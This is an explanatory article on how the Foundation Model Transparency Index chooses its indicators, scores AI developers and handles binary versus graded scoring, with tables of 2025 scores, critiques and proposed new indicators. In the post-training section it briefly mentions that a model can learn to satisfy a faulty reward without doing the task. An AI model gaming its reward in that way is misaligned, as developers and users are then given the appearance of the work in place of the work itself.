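# Designing and Scoring a Foundation Model Transparency Index: Indicators, Weights and Reliability

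## What a transparency index measures and how one is made

A transparency index scores AI developers on how much they tell the public about what went into building their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and, in the latest edition, UC Berkeley have published three times since October 2023. A company's score is the number of questions, out of 100, that it disclosed enough to satisfy.

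A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad mass of data, that people can use for many purposes, from chatbots to coding tools. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. Training data is the text, images, audio or other material from which the model learns. It excludes data that the developer set aside for testing or collected but never used. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Developers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the latest edition, notes that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOPs in 2024. Architecture is the model's internal design, including the kinds of layers it has, how they connect and how many weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) it contains.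 Post-training is the training that follows the first large run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, and it strongly affects how the finished model behaves.

### Why score companies and not only models

Transparency is too broad to measure directly, so a composite index splits it into many narrow measurements and combines them into one number. The United Nations' Human Development Index measures development in the same way, by combining life expectancy, schooling and income. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of the paper on the first edition, defines a composite index as a measure of a complex construct that serves as the basis for scoring or ranking.

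Each point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) records a researcher's judgement that a company's statement meets a written criterion, and two careful people can disagree about that. In a benchmark, every model attempts the same tasks, and anyone with access to the models can rerun the test. The FMTI team states on its repository page that the index is not a benchmark of this kind and that only the team's own scores count as validated.

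Most measurement in AI is of the technology, but Wan and colleagues argue for measuring the companies as well, because companies make the decisions that shape the technology and their incentives influence its direction. A more practical reason is that only the company can supply some facts. Outsiders cannot learn by testing a model what the people who labelled its data earned, how the developer divided its computing power between teams, or whether employees who report a danger have any protection.

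Scoring companies has drawbacks, though. The FMTI team scores each company on one flagship model, so the score reflects what the company has disclosed about that one product. Mistral, a French developer, earned the point for openly released weights in 2024 with Mistral 7B and lost it in 2025, when its flagship was the closed Mistral Medium 3. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the score also depends partly on how much effort the company puts into answering.

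An FMTI score measures disclosure, not conduct, so a high score does not certify good practice. A developer that reports very high carbon emissions from training gets the same point as one that reports low emissions. To earn the point on data workers, a developer must normally disclose the workers' pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them live and the protections they have. However, the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the scored files published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows that the team will also award the point to a developer that discloses it does not know. This rule is defensible for a transparency index because an admission of ignorance is also information.

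Transparency is also different from openness. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a summary by members of the index team, calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. The two often go together, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release the weights of their flagship models and scored below 35 in 2025, while Writer, which keeps its weights closed, came second.

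### The three domains and the five steps

The FMTI team sorts its 100 indicators, as it calls the questions, into three domains. In the 2025 edition:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what goes into building the model: data, labour, compute, training methods and cost.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model itself and its release, including its architecture, capabilities, risks and safeguards.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers use and its consequences, from usage statistics and acceptable-use policies to the reporting of incidents.

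Companies scored lowest on the upstream indicators, earning an average of 9.2 of 34 points, or 27%, compared with 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points (percentages calculated from the published domain means).

Making an edition takes five steps: designing the indicators, selecting the developers, gathering information, scoring, and discussing the results with the companies. The 2025 edition took about a year.

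The team designed the 2025 indicators between January and March 2025, and outside AI researchers and the project's advisory board then reviewed them. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. The data size indicator, for example, requires a company to disclose the amount of training data in suitable units, separately for text, images and other kinds of data, to one significant figure. Its sample answer begins with 3 × 10¹² tokens of text (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The sample answers were new in 2025, and Wan and colleagues credit them with making the companies' disclosures more uniform.

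The selection of companies has changed more from edition to edition. For the first one, Stanford CRFM chose ten developers for their influence, variety and status as established companies. In April 2025 the team wrote to 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. To avoid an index made up only of volunteers, the team added six others: Anthropic and xAI because they work at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. Universities, non-profits and companies that had released no foundation model in 2025 were not eligible. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that this type of transparency does not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three top scorers all do so. Because companies either volunteer or are chosen by the team,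 an edition's mean score is not an estimate for the industry.

The third step produces an evidence file for each company. The seven volunteers had four weeks to write their own, with up to two more on request. For the other six, the team searched company websites, code repositories, research papers, regulatory filings and model cards (short documents in which developers describe a model), then ran an AI agent over the same kinds of source to find what people had missed. A company that writes its own file can use it to publish information for the first time. In 2024, when every company wrote its own file, each released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The process therefore increases the transparency it measures, as the index's makers intend when they describe it as a way to shape companies as well as study them.

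Two team members then independently score every indicator for every company, a total of 1,300 pairs in 2025, and settle disagreements by discussion. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how fine the judgements can be. One indicator asks for the name of the company's web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Anthropic got the point because it names the crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains how it respects site owners' instructions for crawlers. Another indicator asks for all the developer's data processing methods. Anthropic had written that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers gave 0, partly because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. Anthropic also scored 0 on payments for licensed data, where it said only that the information was proprietary. Stanford CRFM explains that the company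 would have earned the point if it had said that its contracts forbade disclosure.

Finally, the team sends each company its scored file, even if the company didn't write the original file. In 2025, companies had a week for a first reply, and many then contested scores or added disclosures through long email exchanges and video meetings. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not written their own files, took part at this stage. The team then finalized the scores, sent the files back for a last check and published them in December.

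### Editions and scores

The table lists the three editions published as of early December 2026. The newest is the 2025 edition. A citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the journal version of the 2025 edition's paper, not to a later edition.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of evidence | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (October) | 10 | Public information that the team found | 37 | 54 |
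| 2024 (May) | 14 | Reports that the developers prepared | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 (December) | 13 | Seven developer-prepared reports, six team-prepared | 40.69 | 95 |

The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For 2025 the team rewrote most of them and made several stricter, so the fall in score from 58 to 40.69 does not by itself show that companies became more secretive.

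The final scores for 2025, out of 100, were:

| Developer | Flagship model | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Developer | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Developer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Developer | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | FMTI team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Developer | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Developer | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Developer | 35 |
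| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Developer | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | FMTI team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | FMTI team | 14 |

These 13 scores add up to 529, which gives the published mean of 40.69. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official results page, rounds it to 41, while Stanford HAI reports it as 40. IBM's high score raises the mean considerably. The median is 35, and the other twelve companies average 36.2.

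Elsewhere in their text, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which would lower the mean to 40.23. Meta's score cannot be 28, because converting its percentages in the paper's chart of 15 of the larger topic groups back into points already gives 31. The same calculation gives Anthropic exactly 43, but the chart leaves out a few small groups, including a three-indicator group on accountability. Full marks in that group would bring Anthropic to 46, so 43 is probably a total that omits those points. Readers can check the totals by counting the indicator-level scores that the project releases. Neither lower score would change the ranking, since Anthropic at 43 would still be ahead of Google and Meta at 28 would still be ahead of Alibaba.

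Some of the paper's group averages don't match its table. Wan and colleagues report that six established technology firms averaged 46.4 and seven startups 35.6, and conclude that the established firms did slightly better. Recalculating from the table, using the paper's own lists of companies in each group, gives nearly equal averages of 41.0 and 40.4. Leaving xAI out of the established firms gives exactly 46.4, so the published figure most likely omits it. The paper also reports the average for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as 30 in the introduction and 25.3 later on, while the table gives 29.7.

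## Choosing indicators for data, compute, architecture and post-training

### From a topic to a scorable question

A topic such as computing power is too vague to score, because one scorer might accept the name of the chip and another might want a total in FLOPs. In 2023, Stanford CRFM said that indicators should be concrete, specific and decidable. The 2025 specifications have four parts meant to meet that standard: name, definition, notes and sample answer. Stanford CRFM's 2023 indicator file had literature references instead of a sample answer.

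Each company's published file repeats the full specification next to the company's answer. The table paraphrases two specifications from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

| Part | A compute indicator | A data indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Compute usage for final training run | Data language composition |
| Definition | Does the developer disclose how much compute the final training run used? | What mix of languages does the training text contain? |
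| Notes | Suitable units, usually FLOPs; an account of how the developer measured or estimated the figure; one significant figure; a total that covers every training stage | Every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, with its share; a brief account of how the developer labelled languages; two significant figures; shares of documents, with an "unknown" category allowed |
| Example | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, measured by the published guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | English 80%, Spanish 5.0%, French 3.0%, Chinese 2.0%, unknown 10%, labelled by a classifier trained on Wikipedia |

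Scorers would disagree if they had only the definitions. The compute notes cover every stage, so a developer can't report the first large run and leave out the rest. They also require a method, so a reader can check the result. For example, IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs for Granite 3.0 8B, a predecessor of its flagship, Granite 3.3. IBM multiplied 832,102 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) by a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour. It also disclosed that the model has 8 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 5.76 × 10²³, within 2% of IBM's number.

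The same arithmetic is one reason some developers refuse to disclose their total FLOPs. Google endorses the Forum's method but withholds its own total. According to Wan and colleagues, Google argues that competitors could combine FLOPs with a parameter count to work out its approach.

A developer can satisfy the language indicator without disclosing the mix of languages its model trained on. IBM reported shares of 80% for English, 2.3% for French, 2.1% for Spanish and so on, and named its labelling tools. It added that these are shares of documents before any subsampling for the training mixture. Developers often sample some sources more heavily than others, so the model may have trained on a rather different mix. The scorers had little ground to withhold the point, because the indicator's notes require shares of documents and don't mention sampling. A tighter version would require shares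 of the tokens on which the model trained.

Scoring each indicator by its own criterion can also miss inconsistencies between answers. IBM reported under one indicator that training took 120 days and under another that it used 768 Nvidia H100 processors. Running continuously for 120 days, those processors would supply 2.2 million GPU-hours, but IBM reported 832,102, or about 45 days of continuous work (calculated from IBM's figures). Interruptions could explain the difference, or the 120 days could include other work. IBM earned the points for both indicators. Scorers have to compare answers across indicators to catch such gaps.

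### The training indicators by topic

The 2023 edition had 32 upstream indicators, mainly on data, data labour, compute and methods. The published percentages for labour and for compute are all multiples of one seventh, which implies seven indicators on each. By 2025 there were nine indicators on compute and only three on labour, which were part of a much larger group on how developers acquire data. The table lists the 34 upstream indicators of 2025 and the two on the model's design.

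| Topic | Number | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | Methods; public datasets; crawling; usage data; notice to users; licensed sources; payment for licences; new human-generated sources; instructions to workers; labour practices; synthetic sources; purpose of synthetic data |
| Data processing | 3 | Methods; purpose; techniques |
| Data properties | 5 | Size; languages; subject domains; external access; replicability |
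| Compute | 9 | Final run; total including experiments; duration; hardware; provider; energy; carbon; water; split between teams |
| Methods | 3 | Training stages; objectives; code |
| Cost and organisation | 2 | Cost of the model; organisation chart |
| Model properties | 2 | Basic properties; deeper properties |

The first data acquisition indicator classifies data by how the developer obtained it: public datasets, crawling, the developer's own products, licences, new human work, generation by models, or some other method. Most of the other acquisition indicators each cover one of these methods. To satisfy them, the developer usually has to disclose the five largest sources by volume and one or two further facts, such as how it tells users that it trains on their chats.

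How a developer classifies its data matters because the questions about workers apply only to new human-generated data. A developer that trains on an existing collection of human preference ratings can count it as a public dataset, and then does not have to disclose who did the rating. IBM stated that it had acquired no new human-generated data, and so earned the points for sources, instructions and labour practices without describing any workers. Its licensed sources include Scale, and the notes on human-generated data give Scale AI, a data-labelling company, as an example of a source of new human data. If IBM means the same company, it avoided questions about pay by listing Scale as a licensed source.

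Companies earned 31% of the acquisition points on average, according to Wan and colleagues, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

The data processing indicators cover what the developer did to its data, why and how. IBM described eight steps in detail, including its rule for discarding documents with a bullet-point ratio above 90%. All three disclosures depend on the same list of steps, so a developer that withholds the list will struggle to earn any of the points.

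**Properties** was the lowest-scoring group, with an average of 15%. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size of their data. The 13 companies earned a total of five points on the other four indicators, and IBM earned four of those (calculated from the published percentages).

Two indicators in this group require less than their names suggest. A developer earns the point for external data access if one named, financially independent party has access, even if outside researchers do not. IBM qualified through Schellman, a firm that had access for a certification audit. For data replicability, a developer must list its public datasets and the data obtainable from third parties, and say where to get both. It doesn't have to describe datasets it made internally, so it can earn the point even when nobody outside could rebuild the training set.

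**Compute.** Nine companies named their compute provider, which a company can do just by stating that it owns its cluster. Only IBM and Writer gave compute totals. Developers disclosed the least about the models that, judging by estimates from the research group Epoch AI, probably used the most compute.

The hardware indicator requires developers to disclose both the type and the number of processors. Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s for Llama 4 but not how many processors it used, so it did not earn the point. A separate indicator for compute including experiments is useful because the final run can be a small part of the total. IBM's total for the Granite 3.0 family was 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about nine times the final run of the 8B model, though that total also includes the other models in the family.

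Roughly half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives. Only IBM released code for training and running its model, though the specification doesn't require this code to match what the company uses internally. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer supplied an organisation chart with the required headcounts or proportions.

The cost indicator requires a currency, a method and one significant figure, but it doesn't specify which costs to include. IBM put Granite 3 8B at $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing. Writer put its model at $7 million to $8 million, all of it for compute and research, and listed no data costs. Both companies earned the point, but a reader can't safely compare the totals.

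**Architecture.** A developer earns the single point for basic model properties only if it discloses all five: the model's input types, output types, size, components and overall architecture. In 2023, several indicators covered these facts, and GPT-4 earned half of the points for model basics even though OpenAI's technical report withheld the model's size and architecture. In 2025, OpenAI earned no points in the corresponding group. The merged indicator is better at preventing developers from earning points for facts that any user can see, but a company that discloses four of the five properties now scores the same as one that discloses none.

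The "deeper model properties" indicator requires developers to disclose enough detail for an outsider to implement the full architecture. A configuration file for a public software library is sufficient.

### Post-training

The index has no post-training group. By a count of the published specifications, eleven indicators bear on it, in four groups and two domains:

- Methods: training stages and their objectives.
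- Data acquisition: human-generated sources, instructions to workers, labour practices, synthetic sources and the purpose of synthetic data.
- Capabilities: a taxonomy, meaning a list, of the abilities that the developer tried to improve in post-training.
- Model mitigations: a taxonomy of the steps taken in post-training to reduce risk, how each step corresponds to a risk, and how well the steps worked.

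No published subtotal therefore shows how open a company is about post-training. A reader has to assemble the picture by hand.

IBM gives a reasonable outline of its training process. It pre-trained the model in two phases, then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample instructions and responses, and then reinforcement learning, in which it learns from a reward. IBM generated synthetic data with five named models, including versions of Mixtral and Phi from other developers. It aimed to improve instruction following, reasoning, code, mathematics and safety.

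Reading the answers together also reveals an inconsistency and an unresolved question. Under objectives, IBM wrote that reinforcement learning made the model's responses more helpful and safer. Under mitigations, it named only supervised fine-tuning, although the notes require a complete list. The scorers accepted both answers. IBM also earned a point for stating that the model is not derived from any other model, although Mixtral and Phi generated some of its training data. The notes on that indicator mention distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but don't specify whether this kind of synthetic data counts.

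The biggest omission is in reinforcement learning. Developers now train models in environments, which are collections of tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, where the model acts and earns a reward for success. No indicator covers which environments a developer used, who built them or what earned a reward. Among the training indicators, reward models (models that grade another model's answers during training) appear only in the notes on energy, carbon and water, as a possible part of the footprint a developer reports. Yet Wan and colleagues themselves observe that reinforcement learning is shifting attention away from pre-training on internet data.

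This is a serious gap, since the reward determines which behaviour the training strengthens, and a model can learn to satisfy a faulty reward without doing the task. The existing indicators don't fill it. Data size suits a fixed stock of text or images better than an environment where a model can make any number of attempts. The compute total combines all stages. The indicator on internal allocation covers the split by team, so it shows post-training separately only if a company divides its work that way, as IBM did when it reported 16%.

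A new indicator could use the same four parts. It might be named "reinforcement learning environments" and defined as whether the developer discloses the five collections of tasks that used the most reinforcement learning compute. Under the notes, the developer would have to state who built each collection and whether the reward came from an automatic test, a human rating or another model's judgement. A sample answer could be "programming tasks from vendor A, 40% of reinforcement learning compute, rewarded by unit tests".

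### The 2025 redesign

The 2025 redesign left only nine indicators unchanged. The team derived another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 from scratch. Some of the new indicators cover developments that the 2023 list missed, such as synthetic data and the protocols through which AI agents communicate. Others add more questions about the company itself, including its organisation chart and its roadmap of future models.

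Wan and colleagues made several criteria stricter because the old ones had rewarded useless statements. In 2023 and 2024, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team gives "text generation" as an example of a description too broad to help anyone. The new criterion requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in post-training. Seven companies met it, while others listed what their models do well without saying whether they had aimed for it. The change is useful because outsiders can test what a model does but can't observe what its maker intended. However, the new criterion excludes abilities that developers didn't aim for, and a company can still meet it with little detail. IBM did so with a list of five items, including "reasoning" and "code".

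Developers must now point to open-source code and prompts for an evaluation to count as reproducible. This rule is much easier to apply than earlier editions' criteria, which set no clear standard, and it responds to research showing that small implementation details can change a result considerably. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met it for capability evaluations. However, the scorer checks that the materials exist, not whether they reproduce the result. IBM earned the point by stating that its benchmarks are public and that common tools can rerun them, without giving its own settings. The rule is also unsuitable for some tests, because a developer that measures whether its model can help make a biological weapon has a good reason not to publish the prompts.

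The limit of five sources came partly from conversations with companies, after they had disclosed nothing on several topics in earlier editions. A company can identify its five largest sources without auditing everything it holds. Ranking by volume could hide small but influential datasets, and post-training datasets are often of this kind. The index reduces this problem by taking the top five within each acquisition route, so that preference ratings don't compete with web text. A bigger weakness is that the index defines a source as the entity or means through which the developer acquires data. The sample answer lists only The Pile and Common Crawl. Common Crawl is an archive of billions of web pages, so a publisher that sees it listed learns almost nothing about whether its own articles are in the training set.

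The hardest choice is how to score information that the developer doesn't have. A company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used. Under the 2025 rules, it can earn the point by stating what information it lacks and naming who has it. The same exception applies when a contract forbids disclosure, and IBM relied on it for Webhose, one of its data suppliers. Vague answers don't qualify, so AI21 Labs earned no environmental points for writing that its compute providers have sustainability programmes.

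The exception is fair to small companies that have no power over a cloud provider, but it also weakens developers' incentive to obtain the information. A large developer can negotiate for energy data and chooses which confidentiality clauses to sign, yet it scores the same whether it obtains the facts or explains why it can't give them. The index could keep the exception and publish the reason for each point: disclosed, not done, not known or barred by contract. Of IBM's 34 upstream points, five rest on statements that it doesn't do the thing in question, and a sixth rests partly on a contract (counted from its scored file). The headline score counts these six the same as the other 28.

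The team also aligned the 2025 indicators with the categories in the European Union AI Office's template for summarizing training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, roughly the same thing as foundation models, to publish such a summary, whether or not they have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and whether or not their model counts as a systemic risk. The requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards.

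Aligning indicators with legal disclosure requirements means companies don't have to sort the same data in two different ways, and it lets the index track the effect of a law. But companies could then gain points simply by complying. If most do, these indicators will measure legal compliance and do little to distinguish the companies that voluntarily disclose more.

### Questions that do not apply

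Some of the sharpest criticism of the first edition came from people who build open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The critique also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. Its main example was BLOOMZ, a model from the open research collaboration BigScience that the index scored under Hugging Face's name. The critics had an interest in the score because they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had.

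The critics counted more than ten questions that could not apply to BLOOMZ or to any research model under a permissive licence. These included how a developer justifies action against users who break its rules, how users can appeal, and what fraction of applications belongs to each market sector. A group that posts weights for anyone to download has no accounts to suspend and no record of who uses the model for what. The critics added that collecting such records would betray users' trust. They also found about ten questions based on the assumption that a developer was storing user data, and BLOOMZ lost a point on seven of them. They rescored the model at 85%, after also correcting what they saw as factual errors.

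In correspondence quoted in the EleutherAI post, the index's makers had already replied that a developer gets the points if it discloses that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee and disclaim everything that someone might later hold against them.

The reply is sound as a general rule, because when a company is silent about user data, a reader can't tell whether it collects none or prefers not to say. But the critics were right about how the rule worked in 2023, when the team scored documents that developers had written before the questions existed. The answer was also fairly obvious for a model that people download and run on their own machines.

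The later procedure removes most of this unfairness for developers that write their own reports, because they see all 100 questions and can answer "we don't do this" where it is true. Under many of the 2025 notes, such an answer earns the point, so a developer can score by disclosing that it gives outsiders no free access credits or that no external body tested the model before release. The rule on missing information also addresses the critique's complaint that questions about energy and carbon penalise small organisations that rent their computers. Companies whose files the team writes are still at a disadvantage, because the team can record only the absences that a company has stated somewhere. Companies that choose to take part can add such statements when they see their draft scores.

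On the broader charge, the team has done more to adopt the critics' description of the index than to refute it. Wan and colleagues present the 2025 edition as a measure of companies, and its rules exclude non-profit and academic developers, so a project like BLOOMZ would no longer receive a score. This avoids an unfair comparison but also removes the developers most likely to demonstrate full disclosure. The team thanks Nathan Lambert, the first-named critic, as one of three outside researchers who reviewed the 2025 indicators.

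The critics also objected that several indicators on one topic can act as levels of a single question, and that the number of indicators on a topic determines its weight in the score. They calculated that access to model weights and training data, which they considered the most fundamental questions, was worth 3 points out of 100. That figure has barely changed in the 2025 edition, which has one indicator each for open weights, external data access and replicability.

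### Finding weak indicators

A team can find many weak indicators by scoring a trial group of developers and counting how many pass each one. If *k* of *n* developers pass an indicator, it separates *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs, meaning pairs in which one developer passes and the other doesn't. With 13 developers, there are 78 pairs. An indicator separates 42 of them if six or seven developers pass, 36 if nine pass, and 22 if only two pass.

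An indicator that every developer passes does not distinguish between them. Four indicators were like this in 2025: the change log, the terms of use, and two on the users and uses that a company permits. They add four points to every total and do not change the ranking. A team might keep such an indicator to detect a company that stops disclosing, or because the information is too important to leave out. Otherwise, it is better to require more disclosure, as the redesign did with capabilities.

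An indicator that no developer satisfies doesn't affect the ranking, but removing it can destroy evidence of what developers don't disclose. In 2023, every developer scored zero on the same 18 of the 100 indicators, including those on who created the training data, its copyright status and its licences. Developers could have met the copyright criterion, which Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* reproduces, with any meaningful breakdown of the data by copyright status, even one that fell short of legal standards. Strict wording therefore doesn't explain the zeros on that indicator. Developers facing copyright lawsuits had an obvious reason not to disclose this information. The 2025 list has no indicator for copyright status, so the index no longer directly records whether developers disclose it.

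The indicator for train-test overlap, which no developer passed in 2025, would be better revised than removed. Train-test overlap is the share of an evaluation's questions that also appeared in the training data, and without that figure a reader can't tell whether a score reflects ability or memorization. The notes require the figure for every capability evaluation a developer reports, so a company that publishes twenty evaluations has ten times as many to check as one that publishes two. This discourages companies from publishing evaluations, and asking only for the five main ones would fix that. Measuring overlap seems feasible, since IBM wrote that it had not done so for Granite 3 but would for Granite 4.

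**The indicator for deeper model properties overlaps with the one for releasing weights.** The published percentages imply that the five companies that passed the first were exactly the five that released their weights: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. People need the architecture to run downloaded weights, and the configuration file that comes with them satisfies the indicator's notes, so in practice a developer that releases its weights gets both points.

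Two indicators can have matching scores without overlapping, especially with only 13 developers. IBM and Writer were the only companies to pass each of these six indicators: final-run compute, total compute, energy, water, model cost and the speed of the model on a standard task. Cost and speed are different facts, but energy and water are much more closely related. IBM multiplied its GPU-hours by a power figure to get 757 megawatt-hours, then multiplied that energy by fixed factors to get carbon and water.

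Two indicators can overlap even when a developer scores differently on them. Meta earned the point for carbon but not for energy, yet its 7.38 million GPU-hours at 700 watts imply about 5,200 megawatt-hours before cooling and other overheads (calculated from Meta's figures). Designers can test any pair by asking whether someone who had the first answer would learn much from the second.

**The indicator cannot apply to some developers.** Counting scores won't reveal this fault, because a developer with nothing to disclose gets the same 0 as one that refuses to disclose. Index designers can find it by writing out the honest answer of a developer for whom the question makes no sense, then checking whether the scoring notes determine the score. In IBM's file, two similar notes led to different scores for the same answer. Asked how well its safety training worked, IBM replied that it couldn't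 measure risk beforehand, because the version without that training doesn't follow instructions and so can't take the tests. Stanford CRFM gave IBM the point for efficacy, where the notes exempt a developer that does not mitigate risk "in this way". It gave the identical answer a 0 for the reproducibility of the same measurement, where the notes exempt only a developer that does not mitigate risk at all.

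## Choosing between binary and graded scores

An index can score each indicator as met or not met, or it can add levels in between for partial answers. Partial answers are common. A company might name the chips it used without disclosing how many, or publish a test result without the code needed to repeat the test.

### Why the FMTI scores 0 or 1

The FMTI team has used binary scores in every edition. In its 2023 paper, Stanford CRFM gave three reasons: decisions are simpler when scorers have only one threshold to apply, narrow criteria leave less room for personal judgement, and simple indicators overlap less.

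The team also acknowledges that binary scores hide some differences in disclosure. Two developers can both score 1 even if one discloses far more, and a developer whose disclosure falls just short gets the same 0 as one that discloses nothing. The team tried to limit this by splitting complex topics into smaller questions.

Scorers can disagree at more points on a scale from 0 to 4, which has four boundaries, than on a binary scale, which has one. But a one-step disagreement on the longer scale affects the total less. If the indicator is worth one point, the total changes by a quarter of a point instead of a whole one.

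The second reason is weaker, because subjectivity comes mainly from vague criteria, not from the number of levels. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) shares four authors with the index and came out four months before its first edition. It scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on twelve requirements in the European Parliament's draft of the law, for a maximum of 48. Its two lead authors scored independently and reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the binary index.

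This comparison is some evidence that scorers can use five levels consistently, and it doesn't support the idea that binary scores produce better agreement. It doesn't prove that graded scoring is more reliable, because the earlier exercise involved 120 scores instead of 1,000, and the scorers had also helped to write the rubric. Bommasani and colleagues also don't specify whether they used the version of kappa that counts a near miss as partial agreement, which would usually raise the figure.

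Stanford CRFM acknowledges that when the 2023 scorers judged that a developer had earned "some version of a half-point", they usually rounded it up to 1. Binary scoring therefore still required them to judge partial answers, but the published scores don't show those judgements. Always rounding up would at least have been consistent, but "usually" implies exceptions, which readers can't identify from the scores.

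By 2025, some partial answers were scoring 0. Anthropic missed the point for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, because it left out key terms. It also missed the point for its data retention policy because Wan and colleagues found it unclear how a user's request to delete data affects the data used for training. OpenAI earned both points. A scale with a middle level could have given Anthropic half a point for each, distinguishing an incomplete policy from no policy.

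### Two companies' chips

Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed about their training hardware in 2024 and 2025. Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors in 2024 but only its GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s in 2025, so it lost the point, and the team lists this as a regression. AI21 Labs kept the same score even though it replaced exact counts (768 A100s and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips) with "about 1,500 processors" of three types, split 60:40 between Nvidia and Google.

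The table applies the binary scale and two possible versions of a graded scale with a middle level. In version A, a company gets 0.5 for disclosing either the type or the amount of hardware and 1 for disclosing both. In version B, it gets 1 only for disclosing a separate count of each type, and 0.5 for disclosing less than that if it still gives a type or a total. Both graded versions are illustrations, not the team's own rules.

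| Disclosure | Binary | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2024: 16,000 A100s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta 2025: H100s, GPU-hours but no count | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI21 Labs 2024: exact count of each type | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI21 Labs 2025: three types, rounded total, split by maker | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A company that discloses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the binary scale, Meta's 2025 answer scores the same as no answer. Both graded versions give it 0.5, but they would also give 0.5 to a company that disclosed how many chips it used without naming them, so readers can't tell from the score which fact is missing.

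Adding a middle level doesn't necessarily capture AI21 Labs' loss of precision. Version A doesn't reflect it at all. Version B does, but it gives AI21 Labs the same score as Meta, even though AI21 Labs disclosed an approximate total and Meta disclosed none. Separating all the answers in the table would take at least four levels, which would add another boundary for scorers to disagree about.

None of the three scales measures how useful the answers are. Meta's 2025 answer is more useful than AI21 Labs' for estimating how much computation went into training. Assuming the H100s ran at 40% of Nvidia's published peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, Meta's 7.38 million GPU-hours come to about 1 × 10²⁵ operations. AI21 Labs' answer doesn't allow such an estimate because it omits the length of the training run. It also omits how many of the roughly 900 Nvidia chips were A100s and how many were H100s,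 which matters because an H100 is about three times as fast at this kind of arithmetic.

So it might be better to fix the criterion here than to add a middle level. If the indicator accepted GPU-hours as a measure of amount, Meta would earn the full point on a binary scale. Designers should try this first, because a graded scale with a poor criterion still awards points for the wrong thing.

A middle level would add nothing to indicators where the change between editions was all or nothing. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and Mistral switched from open to closed weights.

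The published company files, such as Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, preserve some of the detail that a binary score loses. This helps readers who are studying one company but does little for those who see only the ranking.

### Levels disguised as separate questions

The team's third reason, that binary indicators overlap less, did not always hold in the first edition. Splitting a complex topic into simple questions can create overlap, because the answers may depend on one another. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues called some of the yes-or-no questions "virtual levels" of a single question in the EleutherAI critique.

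One of their examples is a pair of questions on unintentional harm, such as bias. The first was whether the developer had rigorously evaluated the risk and reported the results. The second was whether outsiders could reproduce that evaluation. A developer that fails the first question normally fails the second too, because there is no evaluation to reproduce. That leaves three possible results (neither, only the first, or both), which match the levels of a three-level scale.

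| What the developer has done | Two binary indicators | One graded indicator |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation that outsiders can't reproduce | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
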